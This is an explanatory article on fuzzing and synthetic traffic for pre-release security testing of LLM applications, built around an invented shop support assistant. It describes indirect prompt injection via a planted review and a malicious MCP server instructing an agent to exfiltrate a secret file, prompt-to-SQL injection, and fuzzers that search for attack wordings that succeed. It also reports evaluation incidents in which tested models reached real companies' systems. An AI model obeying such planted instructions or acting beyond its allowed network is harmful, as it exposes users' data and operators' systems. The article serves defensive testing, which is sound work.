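# Synthetic traffic and API-level fuzzing for testing LLM applications before release

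## What is an LLM application, and what does it mean to fuzz one?

An LLM application is software that sends input to a large language model (LLM) and uses the model's output to answer users or act on their behalf. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and document search systems are examples. The model only turns text into more text. The surrounding software connects it to users, databases, files and outside services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are set formats that one program uses to send requests to another.

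Fuzzing is automated testing that runs software on many generated inputs and checks for signs of a fault. Before releasing an LLM application, testers usually combine fuzzing with synthetic traffic, which consists of machine-generated requests and sessions that stand in for real users, both ordinary and hostile. They test the whole application because a model can behave flawlessly in a lab evaluation and still be connected to a refund function that never checks whose order it is refunding.

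### One request, from the call to the answer

Many LLM applications are agents, meaning that the model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. A tool is a function or outside service that the model can ask the application to call. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a user asking an agent for the result of 1+1. The agent adds the developer's instructions, including the required reply format, and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) that names a calculator tool and gives "1+1" as its parameter. The agent parses that reply, runs the calculator and returns the result.

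From here on, we use a fuller, invented example: an online shop's support assistant. It has four tools: order lookup, refund, email, and document search over the shop's policies and product pages. Its users have one of three roles. Customers may see and act on only their own orders. Support agents, who are human employees, may see any customer's orders and approve refunds. Administrators may also change the documents and settings.

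Suppose a customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her money back. Her browser sends the message to the user endpoint, the address at which the application accepts chat messages, with a session token that identifies her. The application builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. It passes this prompt to the model-serving API, the interface through which the model runs, often on another company's machines. The model returns JSON that specifies an order lookup with the number 4417. The application runs the lookup, adds the record to the prompt and calls the model again. The second reply specifies a document search on the returns policy, the third specifies a refund of €38, and the fourth contains the sentence that the customer reads.

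*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loop from an ordinary scripted workflow because the model picks the tools and fills in their arguments while the program runs, so the sequence of calls can vary even between similar requests. The paper describes a tool by its input schema (the required fields and their formats), its output, and any side effects. Looking up an order has no significant side effects, but a refund moves money and a sent email can't be recalled. The execution trace is the ordered record of tool calls with their arguments and results. For the broken order, it has three entries: lookup, search, and refund. Testers want the trace as well as the final reply because the two can disagree. For example, the assistant may write that it has returned the money when the trace contains no refund.

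A test can enter this path at four places.

| Interface | What normally arrives there | What a tester can send |
|---|---|---|
| User endpoint | A customer's message and session token | Generated messages and whole conversations, under each of the three roles |
| Retrieved content | Policy pages, product reviews, incoming emails | A document with a planted instruction or a fake record |
| Tool or MCP server | Arguments from the model; results on the way back | Arguments sent directly, without the model, or false results |
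| Model-serving API | The assembled prompt; the model's reply | Simulated replies: broken JSON, unknown tool names, errors, very long text |

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. If the shop gets its email tool from an MCP server instead of writing its own, part of the application's behaviour depends on code that somebody else maintains.

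What a test can show depends on where its input enters the application. A tester who calls the refund function directly with a hostile argument learns quickly whether the function is safe, but not whether any customer could get the model to produce that argument. If the tester works only through the chat box, the model may refuse a crude attack and never call a broken function. Wu and colleagues warn that such refusals can hide weaknesses in the tools themselves.

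### Where fuzzing comes from

Fuzzing is much older than language models. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount that one of them had logged on to his workstation from home over a telephone line during a storm. Rain put spurious characters on the line, and they were surprised that these crashed programs. They then wrote a random character generator called fuzz and fed its output to 88 utility programs across seven versions of UNIX. On each system where they ran the full test, between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung, including the popular text editors vi and emacs. UW-Madison's project web page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, traces the work to a class assignment from the autumn of 1988 and gives December 1990 as the date of journal publication.

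Every fuzzer needs an oracle, the rule or instrument that decides whether a test has exposed a fault. In the UNIX study, a program failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise, even if its output made no sense. This coarse oracle made the method easy to apply, because nobody had to specify what each of 88 programs should do with random input.

One of the crashes resembles the faults of LLM applications. When the command shell csh could not find a command, it put the user's characters into an error message and passed the message to a formatting function. That function treats a percent sign as the start of an instruction. If the user's characters included one, the function tried to carry out the instruction, and the shell crashed. The programmer had assumed that the text was safe to print, but it could contain instructions.

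*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995), a follow-up study, found the systems noticeably more reliable, though they still failed at significant rates. Fuzzing has since become routine. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers continuously, has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025).

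### The loop

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs the program expects. Fuzz testing uses fuzzing to check whether the program violates a security policy, which can concern anything a tester can observe in a run. A plain question about an order is an expected input, so it is not a fuzz input under this definition. This is one reason to keep a separate name for synthetic traffic.

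Modern fuzzers work in a loop. To test the support assistant, a fuzzer might first pick a seed, a starting input from which it derives others, such as the message about order 4417. It then applies a mutation, a change that produces the next test, by replacing the number with 4418, which belongs to another customer. It executes the test by sending the new message under the first customer's session, and collects feedback from the run, such as that the assistant called order lookup and then email, a pair that no earlier test had produced. An oracle then checks the run against the policy that no customer may see another's order. If the run breaks the policy, the fuzzer saves the message and the trace as a proof of concept, an input with evidence that demonstrates the vulnerability. If the run breaks no policy but shows new behaviour, the fuzzer adds the message to its pool of seeds for further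 mutation. The loop ends when time or money runs out.

Not every fuzzer has all these parts. The original fuzz program had only random characters and an oracle, with no seeds in this sense and no feedback. Manès and colleagues describe later fuzzers that mutate seeds but never update the pool.

Fuzzers also differ in how much of the program they can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, which for the support assistant are the messages the fuzzer sends and the answers that come back. A grey-box fuzzer also uses partial knowledge of the program's internals, such as source code or execution traces, to guide its testing. A white-box fuzzer analyzes the program's full logic, which makes it slower. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between the three are not always clear. For an LLM application, much depends on whether the tester can access the log of tool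 calls.

A fuzzer normally looks for any violation of its policy, while a red team starts from something an attacker would want, such as a refund on an order he never paid for, and tries any route that might lead there. The two combine easily. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) give their fuzzer a list of tasks an attacker might set, such as reading a secret file and uploading its contents, and let it search for wording that gets an agent to carry one out. They call this blue teaming because developers run it against their own agent, though the search still pursues an attacker's goal.

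### Why random bytes are not enough

Sending random characters to the support assistant would find few bugs beyond the endpoint that unpacks the customer's message. That endpoint is still worth testing, and because it is conventional code, fuzzing methods for REST APIs (the usual style of web interface) work on it as they do on any other web service. Fuzzing becomes harder after the endpoint, where the input becomes a prompt.

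Flipping one bit in the word "refund" can turn it into "refune". Liu and colleagues argue that such mutations cannot change a prompt's meaning, which is what determines the tool the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues go further and say that an agent would reject the damaged prompt. That seems too strong, since models routinely understand text with typing errors, but either way the run tests nothing new. These arguments rest largely on reasoning about how such systems work. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, whose fuzzer found 19 vulnerabilities when it started from stock attack strings and ready-made prompts, and 34 when it wrote its starting prompts for each tool.

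Test inputs written as whole sentences can also fail to find faults if they ignore what the application is for. Sauter, in *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, imagines a chatbot that finds hotels within a budget and rejects anything that is not about a trip. It might refuse all 10,000 stock attack phrases in a file, while the same attacks would be more likely to work if they were wrapped in a search for a room in Miami under $500. She adds that what counts as a fault also depends on the application. Writing the opening of a ghost story is a fault in a chatbot meant to answer support tickets, but not in one meant to help novelists. Sauter writes for Promptfoo, which offers a tool that generates tailored attacks, so her dismissal of the rival method calls for some caution, though the hotel example holds regardless of her affiliation.

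Mutation therefore has to work on meaning. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory between sessions, offers one way to do this. Its fuzzer can keep the memory fixed and change the question by rewording it, pointing it at a different target, or asking for something the memory does not contain. It can also keep the question fixed and change a copy of the memory. For example, if the support assistant remembers a delivery address, the fuzzer can ask about it in new words, ask about somebody else's address, or change the address in the copy and ask the original question.

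Fuzzing a conversation poses a difficulty already known from network protocols. Liggesmeyer and colleagues use SMTP, the protocol for sending email, to show that whether a message is valid depends on the messages before it, so mutating a recorded exchange often breaks it. Similarly, "Yes, go ahead" accepts a refund if the support assistant offered one in the previous turn, but means nothing at the start of a session.

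The second obstacle is feedback. Many successful fuzzers track branch coverage, a measure of which branches in the code have run, and further mutate inputs that reach new branches. This works because each branch in a conventional program corresponds to a distinct behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that this link is much weaker in an agent. A coding agent may run the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites it, because the model chooses the action and the code only carries it out. Branch coverage would not distinguish these runs, so Zhang and colleagues record the sequence of tool calls instead.

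Then there is chance. A conventional fuzzer can usually replay a crashing input and get the crash again. With an agent, the same input can give different runs, and Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how different. He gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each, for 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any variation came from the models. To compare the order of tools in two runs, *s* and *s′*, he computed

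similarity = 1 − EditDist(*s*, *s′*) / max(|*s*|, |*s′*|),

where EditDist counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If the support assistant runs lookup, search, refund on one occasion and lookup, refund on the next, one deletion separates them, the longer sequence has three calls, and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average in the experiment was 0.87. For arguments he took the share of field-and-value pairs that two runs had in common, out of all the pairs that either used, and there the average was only 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time.

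Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign because it did not predict whether a task succeeded. Variation in the order of tools did. The half of the cases with the more consistent order reached 90.2 per cent correct, compared with 61.2 per cent for the other half. His conclusion about arguments is less reassuring for security testing. A search phrase can vary harmlessly, but when the argument is the number of the order to refund or the recipient of an email, one changed value may be the entire fault. The models he tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer recent, and newer ones may vary more or less.

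A model's temperature setting controls how readily it picks words other than the most likely next one. Yagubyan left it at 1.0, the usual default. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent runs, found that output still varies at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes it deterministic. The spread in success rates between repeated experiments never shrank at temperature zero, and in some cases it grew.

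A single passing run is therefore weak evidence that a fault is absent. Testers repeat each test and report a trigger rate, the share of runs in which the fault appears. A fault with a trigger rate of one in ten has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of not appearing in ten independent runs, yet the shop's thousands of daily customers would trigger it within minutes.

### Five kinds of fault

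A taint-style vulnerability lets attacker-controlled input reach a sink without adequate checks. A sink is an operation that an attacker could misuse, such as running a shell command or a database query. Liu and colleagues describe one such vulnerability, since patched, in a popular open-source agent. One of the agent's tools searched documents with a permission check. If the search text contained a certain keyword, the tool passed whatever followed the colon to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as program code. An attacker only had to send an ordinary-looking search request, phrased so that the model would pick this tool and copy the attacker's text into the argument. In the support assistant, the order lookup might paste the order number from the model's JSON directly into a query written in SQL, the standard database language. Any extra SQL in the order number would then run as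 part of the query. Pedro and colleagues demonstrated this route from chat message to database in 2023, on applications built with the LangChain framework, and called it prompt-to-SQL injection.

Broken authorisation means that the application performs an action for someone who has no right to it. The support assistant's refund tool might check that order 4418 exists and that the amount is correct, but not that the person in the session placed the order. A customer could then trigger the fault with a well-formed request that gives someone else's order number, and the tool would run as written. An oracle that detects only crashes and hangs would miss every such fault, and most error logs would not record it.

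Data leakage occurs when information reaches someone who should not have it. For example, the support assistant's document index might hold the shop's supplier contracts as well as its returns policy, so that a customer's question about prices brings back a paragraph about wholesale margins. This differs from broken authorisation because the customer may be entitled to make every tool call in that run, and the mistake is in what the index contains. Testers look for such leaks by planting unique fake records, called canaries, in the test data. If a canary appears in the wrong place, there is a leak.

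Prompt injection means putting instructions in text so that the model follows them against the developer's intent. The attacker can type the instructions directly or hide them in content that the application reads, such as a web page or a file, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a product review in the shop's document index might tell any assistant that reads it to send the current customer's order history to an outside address. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, when search engines and assistants had just begun to read web pages for their users. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, has since ranked prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications.

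Crashes and resource exhaustion are the oldest class of failure, and the only one that the UNIX study's oracle would catch. In an LLM application they also waste time and money on model calls. If no document answers a customer's question, the support assistant might keep searching the documents with slightly different words until it hits a time limit or uses up the day's budget.

The classes overlap because indirect prompt injection describes how an attack enters the application, while most of the others describe what happens after something has gone wrong. If a planted review causes a refund to the wrong person, the application has both an injection fault and an authorisation fault. Repairing the first means changing how the application treats retrieved text, and repairing the second means fixing authorisation in the refund tool. The second repair would have prevented the loss even if the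 model had followed the review's instructions.

### Two attackers

One kind of attacker is a malicious user. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent's developers are honest, that its environment is uncompromised, and that the attacker can only send prompts in the normal way, over the web or on the machine where the agent runs. This attacker can still take over a server if a prompt can reach a sink such as `eval`. The victims are the operator and the other users. In the shop, the attacker is a customer with a real account and session who wants somebody else's refund.

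Zhang and colleagues assume the other kind of attacker, who cannot interact with the agent directly but controls something it will read or use, such as a website, a document, a public code repository or an MCP server. The user is then innocent and often the victim. In their example, a developer connects Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to a security scanner on an MCP server, unaware that an attacker runs the server. The scanner returns reasonable warnings for a while. Later, instead of a scan result, it returns an instruction to read a secret file and send the contents to an outside address. The crudest version of this attack fails because Gemini CLI treats the message as suspicious and ignores it. Zhang and colleagues built their fuzzer to search for versions that succeed.

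Tests for the two attackers must be built differently. To imitate the malicious user, a tester sends hostile messages to the user endpoint from an ordinary customer account. To imitate the third party, the tester plants text in a review or a tool's result, then poses as an innocent user and sends a harmless request that leads the assistant to read it. For example, the tester might ask whether a kettle is any good after planting the text in a review of that kettle.

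## How is synthetic traffic made, and where is it run?

Testers get synthetic traffic from three sources: the formal description of an interface, a language model that plays a user, and recordings of real users. A plan for the support assistant would mix them, because each has gaps the others can fill.

### Schemas, simulated users and recordings

The easiest requests to generate come from a schema. The refund tool's schema might list an order number, an amount and a reason, with the type of each. A generator can use this to produce thousands of requests in seconds, including some with no amount, a negative amount or a reason 50,000 characters long. However, the schema does not list the orders that exist, so most generated requests will name an order that is not in the test database, and the tool will reject them before it reaches any interesting code. Testers can avoid this by using values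 from records they have put in the database. Schema-derived requests suit the endpoint and the tools, but they look nothing like what customers write, so they have to be turned into sentences before they can go through the chat box.

A language model can write the customer's messages and keep up a conversation. The tester gives the model a role and passes it each of the assistant's replies, so it can answer whatever the assistant asks, which a fixed script can't do. But simulated customers may be too easy to serve. They tend to write full sentences, supply the order number without being asked and accept a polite refusal, while a real customer might send just "??". The tester can instruct the model to be terse or angry, but then the traffic contains only the kinds of customer the tester thought of. If the same model plays both customer and assistant, each may also interpret the other's messages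 more accurately than it would messages from another source.

Models can also fail at writing test inputs. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* describes fuzzai, an internal tool in which a model rewords seed prompts while keeping their meaning. The rewriting model's guardrails sometimes blocked the text. At other times, the attack in the seed worked on the rewriting model, or the model carried out the request instead of rewording it. A tester who overlooks this may send a refusal to the application as if it were an attack and record a pass. Salesforce therefore added automatic judges that detect failed rewrites. The company credits the method with nearly 60 findings across eight of its technologies, but doesn't compare it with a simpler method.

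Recorded traffic has the variety that generated traffic lacks, such as typing errors, pasted tracking pages and three questions in one message. Fuzzers for network protocols commonly start from recorded traffic. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its seeds from real traffic to the server under test. Speedscale's vendor page *Catch Prompt Misfires Before They Burn Trust in LLM* proposes the same for LLM applications, by capturing common user queries, replaying them through the prompt logic and checking that the output still has the right format.

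Before a first release, though, the shop has no recorded traffic to replay. It could use chat logs from its human support team, although people may write differently to a person than to a machine. Recordings also contain personal data, which the shop has to remove before testing. Names and addresses in fixed fields are easy to find, but a remark about a neighbour's illness in the middle of a complaint is much harder to catch, and a filter strict enough to do so will also delete some of the unusual details that made the recording useful. Replacements also have to be consistent. If order 4417 becomes order 9001 in one message, it must become 9001 in later messages and in the database.

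A long recording also stops making sense once the new version of the assistant replies differently. One solution is to replay only the opening message and let a model play the customer from there.

### Why testers also send ordinary requests

An assistant that refused every message would pass almost every hostile test. Ordinary traffic shows whether the application works at all, and it also exposes failures that occur without an attacker.

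In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built a fuzzer for such failures, which they suspected came from the documentation that tells the model what each tool does. Their running example is a map search tool that fails on any query of 100 characters or more, a limit its documentation does not mention.

To look for runtime errors, ToolFuzz first runs a tool without a model. It finds the expected input formats in the tool's code, fills them with dictionary words, invented addresses and similar values, and keeps the arguments that raise an error. It then gives the agent's model the tool's documentation and tells it to call the tool with those arguments. If the model declines, ToolFuzz treats the arguments as contrary to the documentation and drops them. Otherwise, a model writes a request that would lead to those arguments, such as a search for places at a very long address. ToolFuzz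 keeps the request only if the tool also fails when the whole agent handles it.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because there are no reference answers to compare them with. ToolFuzz sends several wordings of the same request and compares the results. In the map example, a request for a grocery store near San Jose returned nothing, while a request for a supermarket near "SJ USA" returned ten places. ToolFuzz flags a group of requests only if the tool's arguments and outputs both differ and the agent's answer disagrees with the majority answer from a model that has no access to the tool.

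Milev and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models, on 32 public LangChain tools and 35 tools they wrote themselves. They compared it with asking a model to write test requests from a tool's documentation, with or without its source code.

| Method | Requests sent to find runtime errors | Distinct errors found | Requests sent to find wrong answers | Requests flagged | Flags confirmed by hand |
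|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| Model with documentation and source code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |

For runtime errors, ToolFuzz saved requests but did not find more faults. It needed about a sixth as many requests as the model with source code, which found one more distinct error. For wrong answers its lead is large, but many of its flags were mistaken. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that turn out to be wrong:

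FDR = FP / (FP + TP) = 534 / (534 + 622) = 46 per cent,

where FP counts the false alarms and TP the confirmed cases. The paper's abstract calls its false positive rate low, which is true only beside the 91 and 92 per cent of the simpler methods. A developer working through the list would dismiss almost every second item. Nor do 622 confirmed requests mean 622 faults, since many requests can expose the same one. In the search for runtime errors, 999 failing requests came down to 41 distinct errors.

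In one confirmed case, the agent was asked to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for cancer papers from 2020 and returned one from 2024. The tool's documentation left out PubMed's special syntax for dates, so the model put "2020" among the search words. Adding the syntax to the documentation fixed the fault. The support assistant could fail in the same way when a customer asks about "the order from last March", and no collection of attacks would reveal it.

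Milev and colleagues also gave a model the failing requests and had it rewrite the documentation. On a benchmark of file-management tasks, the agent's success rate with one set of tools rose from 22.2 to 33.4 per cent. A rewrite based only on the documentation and source code reached 31.9 per cent, so most of that gain did not depend on fuzzing. The failing requests helped more with a tool that runs terminal commands, where success reached 30.4 per cent with them and at most 25.4 per cent without them.

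Ordinary traffic also gives the tester a baseline for spotting unusual sessions. If a normal refund takes three tool calls and four model calls, a refund session with forty calls is worth checking even if the final answer seems fine.

Synthetic traffic also shows how often guardrails block legitimate requests. A filter that looks for attempts to override the developer's instructions might block a customer who writes "ignore my previous message, the parcel has turned up". Salesforce used its synthetic prompts to help train and test a detector for prompt injection. After several rounds, the detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches) improved by 27 per cent, and its false positive rate fell to a third of the previous model's. These figures are relative, but the absolute rate matters more to a shop. If the old false positive rate was 9 per cent, the new one would be 3 per cent, and a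 shop that receives 5,000 legitimate messages a day would still block 150 of them.

### Building one session

To test whether a planted kettle review can make the support assistant send a customer's orders to an outside address, the tester first creates two customers in the test database, Anna and Boris, with a few orders each. Every sensitive record gets its own canary, an invented detail that shows which record leaked if it turns up where it shouldn't. Boris's delivery address is on a street that does not exist, one of Anna's orders carries a gift message with an invented surname, and a supplier contract names an invented factory. Canaries should look like ordinary data, since a model might recognise a label such as "CANARY-001" as part of a test and handle it differently.

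The tester then adds the review to the document index and checks that a search for the kettle returns it. If the review ranks eleventh and the assistant reads only the top ten results, the session will pass even though the assistant never read the review.

Next, the test program logs in as Anna through the shop's normal login page and receives a session token, as a browser would. Writing a token by hand would be quicker, but it would skip the code that ties each token to a customer and a role, and an authorisation fault could be in that code.

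A model plays Anna. Its instructions tell it to decide whether to buy the kettle and to find out when her toaster will arrive. They also include the facts Anna knows, such as her order number, and a limit of six turns. They don't mention the planted review, because the model might otherwise steer the conversation towards it or warn the assistant.

In her first message, Anna asks whether the kettle is any good, and the assistant searches the documents and reads the review. In her second, she asks about the toaster, and the assistant looks up her order. The prompt now contains both the hostile instruction and data worth stealing. In her third, she asks for a summary by email, which gives the assistant a legitimate reason to use the email tool. A one-message test would have ended before the prompt contained any data to steal.

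After the last turn, the test program saves the messages, the execution trace, any outgoing email and all changes to the database, and searches them for canaries. Anna's canary is allowed to appear in a reply to Anna, but not in an email to an outside address. Boris's canary should not appear anywhere in this session. A search for the exact text will miss a canary that the model has translated or paraphrased, so a clean search does not prove that nothing leaked.

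### A traffic plan for the support assistant

The assistant has four tools and three roles, and the tester is looking for five classes of fault, which makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. At 20 sessions per combination, the plan requires 1,200 sessions. Twenty is only a planning figure, since the number of repetitions needed depends on how often the fault is triggered. The tester could also use the 20 sessions for different conversations, or for four conversations run five times each.

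Some of the 60 combinations are meaningless. Support agents and administrators may look up and refund any customer's order, so broken authorisation and data leakage don't apply to those two roles when they use those two tools. That removes eight combinations. Administrators may change the documents, so presumably they may read them all, which removes the same two failures from document search for that role. The remaining 50 combinations need 1,000 sessions.

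The tester can give the other 200 sessions to ordinary traffic, which the plan has so far left out. Running 16 sessions for each of the twelve pairs of tool and role uses 192 of them. Some of these sessions should cover the cases where the tester has just crossed out a hostile test. For example, a support agent's lookup of a stranger's order must succeed, but an overcautious guardrail might refuse it.

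Running all 50 combinations shows only that the tester tried each tool with each relevant role and fault class, not which argument values the sessions used. All 20 sessions on broken authorisation in the refund tool could request the same €38 refund on one of Boris's orders. That combination would count as covered under the plan, although no session had tried another customer's order, a partial refund or an amount above the purchase price.

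It doesn't measure sequences of calls either. Four tools allow 4 sequences of one call, 16 of two and 64 of three, or 84 in all, before the tester varies any role or argument. Under the plan, a session that called lookup, search and refund would count the same as one that called refund alone. Some bugs depend on state left by earlier calls, so exposing them may take a series of individually valid calls. *ToFu* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for individual tools, acknowledges this limit of single-tool testing and describes finding useful sequences across large collections of tools as an open problem. ToolFuzz has the same limit, since it also tests one tool at a time.

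The traces from the 1,200 sessions contain every sequence and argument that occurred, so the tester can at least list and count the distinct ones to find gaps that the plan doesn't show.

### Copies, simulations and resets

Running twelve hundred sessions against the live shop would refund real money and email real customers. The tester therefore needs a separate environment and has to decide which parts of it should be real.

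A copy is a second installation of the shop's software, filled with invented data. A simulated service, or mock, only returns prepared replies. Mocks are fast and repeatable, and they can produce failures on demand. Speedscale gives timeouts, blank completions and incomplete replies as examples. It also notes that a mock of the model-serving API lets testers simulate heavy load without paying for tokens (the units of text that providers bill for).

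However, a mock can't contain the bugs of the service it replaces. If the simulated refund tool always returns "done", no test will reveal that the real one never checks who placed the order. A mock of the model shows how the application handles a given reply, but not whether the model would ever produce it. Mocks also go stale, and Speedscale notes that plausible answers can hide outdated data. For the support assistant, it makes sense to copy everything the shop wrote and simulate only the payment provider and email delivery. Even a good copy differs from the original in size. The planted review will rank higher in an index of 50 documents than in one of 50,000.

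Salesforce also began to look into synthetic environments in which agents could act when it moved from testing chat models to testing agents. It did so because a privacy fault may appear only when an agent calls a function that retrieves records from a database.

The environment also needs its own credentials, meaning accounts and keys that work nowhere else. If the assistant prints the database password during a canary session, that password should open only the test database. Tests are less realistic when these credentials have different permissions from the live ones. For example, if the test account can only read the database but the live account can also write to it, an injected command that deletes orders would fail in the test and succeed after release.

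After each session, the tester has to restore the starting state. If one session refunds order 4417, the next attempt may fail because the money has already gone back, and the tester could mistake that failure for a working authorisation check. Fuzzers for network protocols have the same problem. Wang and colleagues explain that AFLNET, an early one, restarts the server for every test, and that the time spent starting, waiting and shutting down makes it much slower than a fuzzer for ordinary programs. Some later tools instead return to a saved snapshot of the running server, which also lets them skip the opening messages that several tests share.

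For the support assistant, a snapshot would have to include the database, the document index, the outbox and anything the assistant remembers between sessions. Resetting all this makes results comparable, but it hides faults that build up over time, such as one customer's messages slowly corrupting the assistant's memory. Testers can look for those faults with a few long runs without resets.

Model calls also cost money. With five customer messages per session and three model calls to answer each, 1,200 sessions need 18,000 calls for the assistant, plus 6,000 for the simulated customer. One session stuck in a loop can add thousands more, so testers set a limit for each session and another for the whole campaign. These limits cut off the behaviour that resource exhaustion tests are meant to find, so testers should treat a session that reaches one as a possible finding rather than a failed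 run.

### Closing the network

The environment should also block outgoing connections, except to the few addresses the application needs. Without such a block, models under test entered the systems of real organisations, as Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026. Those tests measured how well models can hack, but the same configuration failure could occur in application fuzzing.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions to its models stated that they had no internet access, while a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor its testing contractor, Irregular, knew this. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Gold reported in *An AI model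 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Irregular called it exactly the same issue. Google's case came from a test in May, again run by Irregular, which said that internet access had been unintentionally available, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

All three cases involve the same contractor, so they are weak evidence of how often test environments are misconfigured. They do show that specialists can leave a network open for months without noticing. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck recommends denying outbound connections by default and logging every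 attempt. For the support assistant, the test program could try to connect to an outside server from each machine before every campaign, and stop if any connection succeeds.

Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Gold cites a person familiar with the Meta incident who said that some test environments allow limited internet access to imitate real conditions. In a sealed network, a tool that fetches web pages has nothing to fetch, and an attack that sends data to an outside address is blocked even if the assistant did everything the attacker wanted. The tester can restore much of this realism by running a server inside the test network that answers at the attacker's address. If Anna's orders arrive there, the test has exposed the fault without any data leaving the network. The model-serving API is harder to replace. If it runs on another company's machines, the tester has to leave that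 one connection open and send only invented data through it.

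## What can be found by calling tools and servers directly?

The support assistant's refund tool is an ordinary function. The model normally supplies its arguments, but a test program can also supply them, including values that a model would rarely write. The program needs a machine-readable description of the interface that lists the operations, the fields each one takes and their types. For a REST API, this is usually an OpenAPI specification (formerly called Swagger). For an MCP server, it is the list of tools that the server returns on request. From either one, a fuzzer can generate valid requests, near-valid requests with one thing wrong, and malformed requests that break the message format. A malformed request usually fails at the first check, while a near-valid one may pass that check and reach the code behind it.

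### RESTler and sequences of requests

Requests generated from a schema alone mostly name records that do not exist. Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, solved this problem for cloud services with a tool now called RESTler. Their simplest example is a blog service with five types of request: list the posts, create one, read one, update one and delete one.

RESTler first turns each type of request into a template. The address and field names stay fixed, and the other values come from a small dictionary, for example 0 or 1 for whole numbers and "sampleString" or the empty string for text. RESTler also works out what each request needs and what its response supplies. For example, creating a post returns the id needed to read, update or delete it, so creation has to come first. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) calls this a producer-consumer dependency.

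Next, RESTler builds sequences one request at a time. It extends each sequence it has kept by appending, in turn, each type of request whose dependencies the earlier responses satisfy. It runs the sequence with every combination of dictionary values in the new request, copying the real id from the first response into the later requests. If the last response has a status code in the 200s, which means success, RESTler keeps the sequence and extends it in the next round. Otherwise it discards the sequence and logs the error, so it never builds on a combination that the service rejects. It counts code 500, an internal server error, as a bug.

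To test whether RESTler needs both the dependencies and learning from responses, Atlidakis and colleagues planted a bug in the blog service that appeared only when an update included the checksum of the existing post. Without the dependencies, RESTler never found the bug, and its coverage stopped at 130 lines of code. With the dependencies but no learning from responses, it found the bug and covered about 150 lines, but needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. With both, it reached the same coverage in under 800 tests and 179 seconds. The service had only 189 lines, and the researchers wrote it for the experiment, so the reduction in tests and time may differ on other software.

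RESTler also found bugs in GitLab, a widely used service for storing code. One bug took two requests, the first to create a project and the second to post a change to a branch whose name was the empty string. GitLab passed the empty name to a library, which raised an error that the calling code did not handle. Most of the GitLab bugs similarly took a few valid requests to reach an interesting state and then one unexpected value.

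The number of possible request sequences grows quickly, however. For one group of GitLab requests, five hours of exhaustive search reached only sequences of three. Atlidakis and colleagues therefore made a faster search the default, which adds each type of request to only one existing sequence per round. It covered slightly less code but triggered the same HTTP 500 errors.

A test program for the shop could place an order and then refund it twice. If the second refund succeeds, the shop has paid twice, but RESTler treats the response as a success because its status code is in the 200s. Atlidakis and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle misses faults that do not show in the status code.

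### What later fuzzers changed

Some later work concerns how to choose requests. *foREST* (2022) arranges the dependencies as a tree instead of a graph, APIRL uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), and LlamaRestTest uses small language models. Other work adds oracles. *MINER* (2023) describes a rule for deleted data, in which the fuzzer creates a record, deletes it, then requests it, and reports a fault unless the service returns an error in the range for bad requests.

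In *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) list 18 REST fuzzers and observe that researchers still compare such tools mainly by code coverage and the number of 500 errors. Many of the tools cannot log in as a user. This is a serious gap for an application like the shop's, where the most damaging faults concern what each user is allowed to do.

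Their own additions run after an ordinary fuzzing session and reuse its successful requests. To look for SQL injection, for example, they take a request that succeeded in under two seconds and add text to one of its fields that would make a database pause for five seconds. If the altered request takes more than five seconds, the database has probably run the text as a command. The altered text must still satisfy the schema, or the service would reject the request before any database code ran.

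### Four requests to the refund tool

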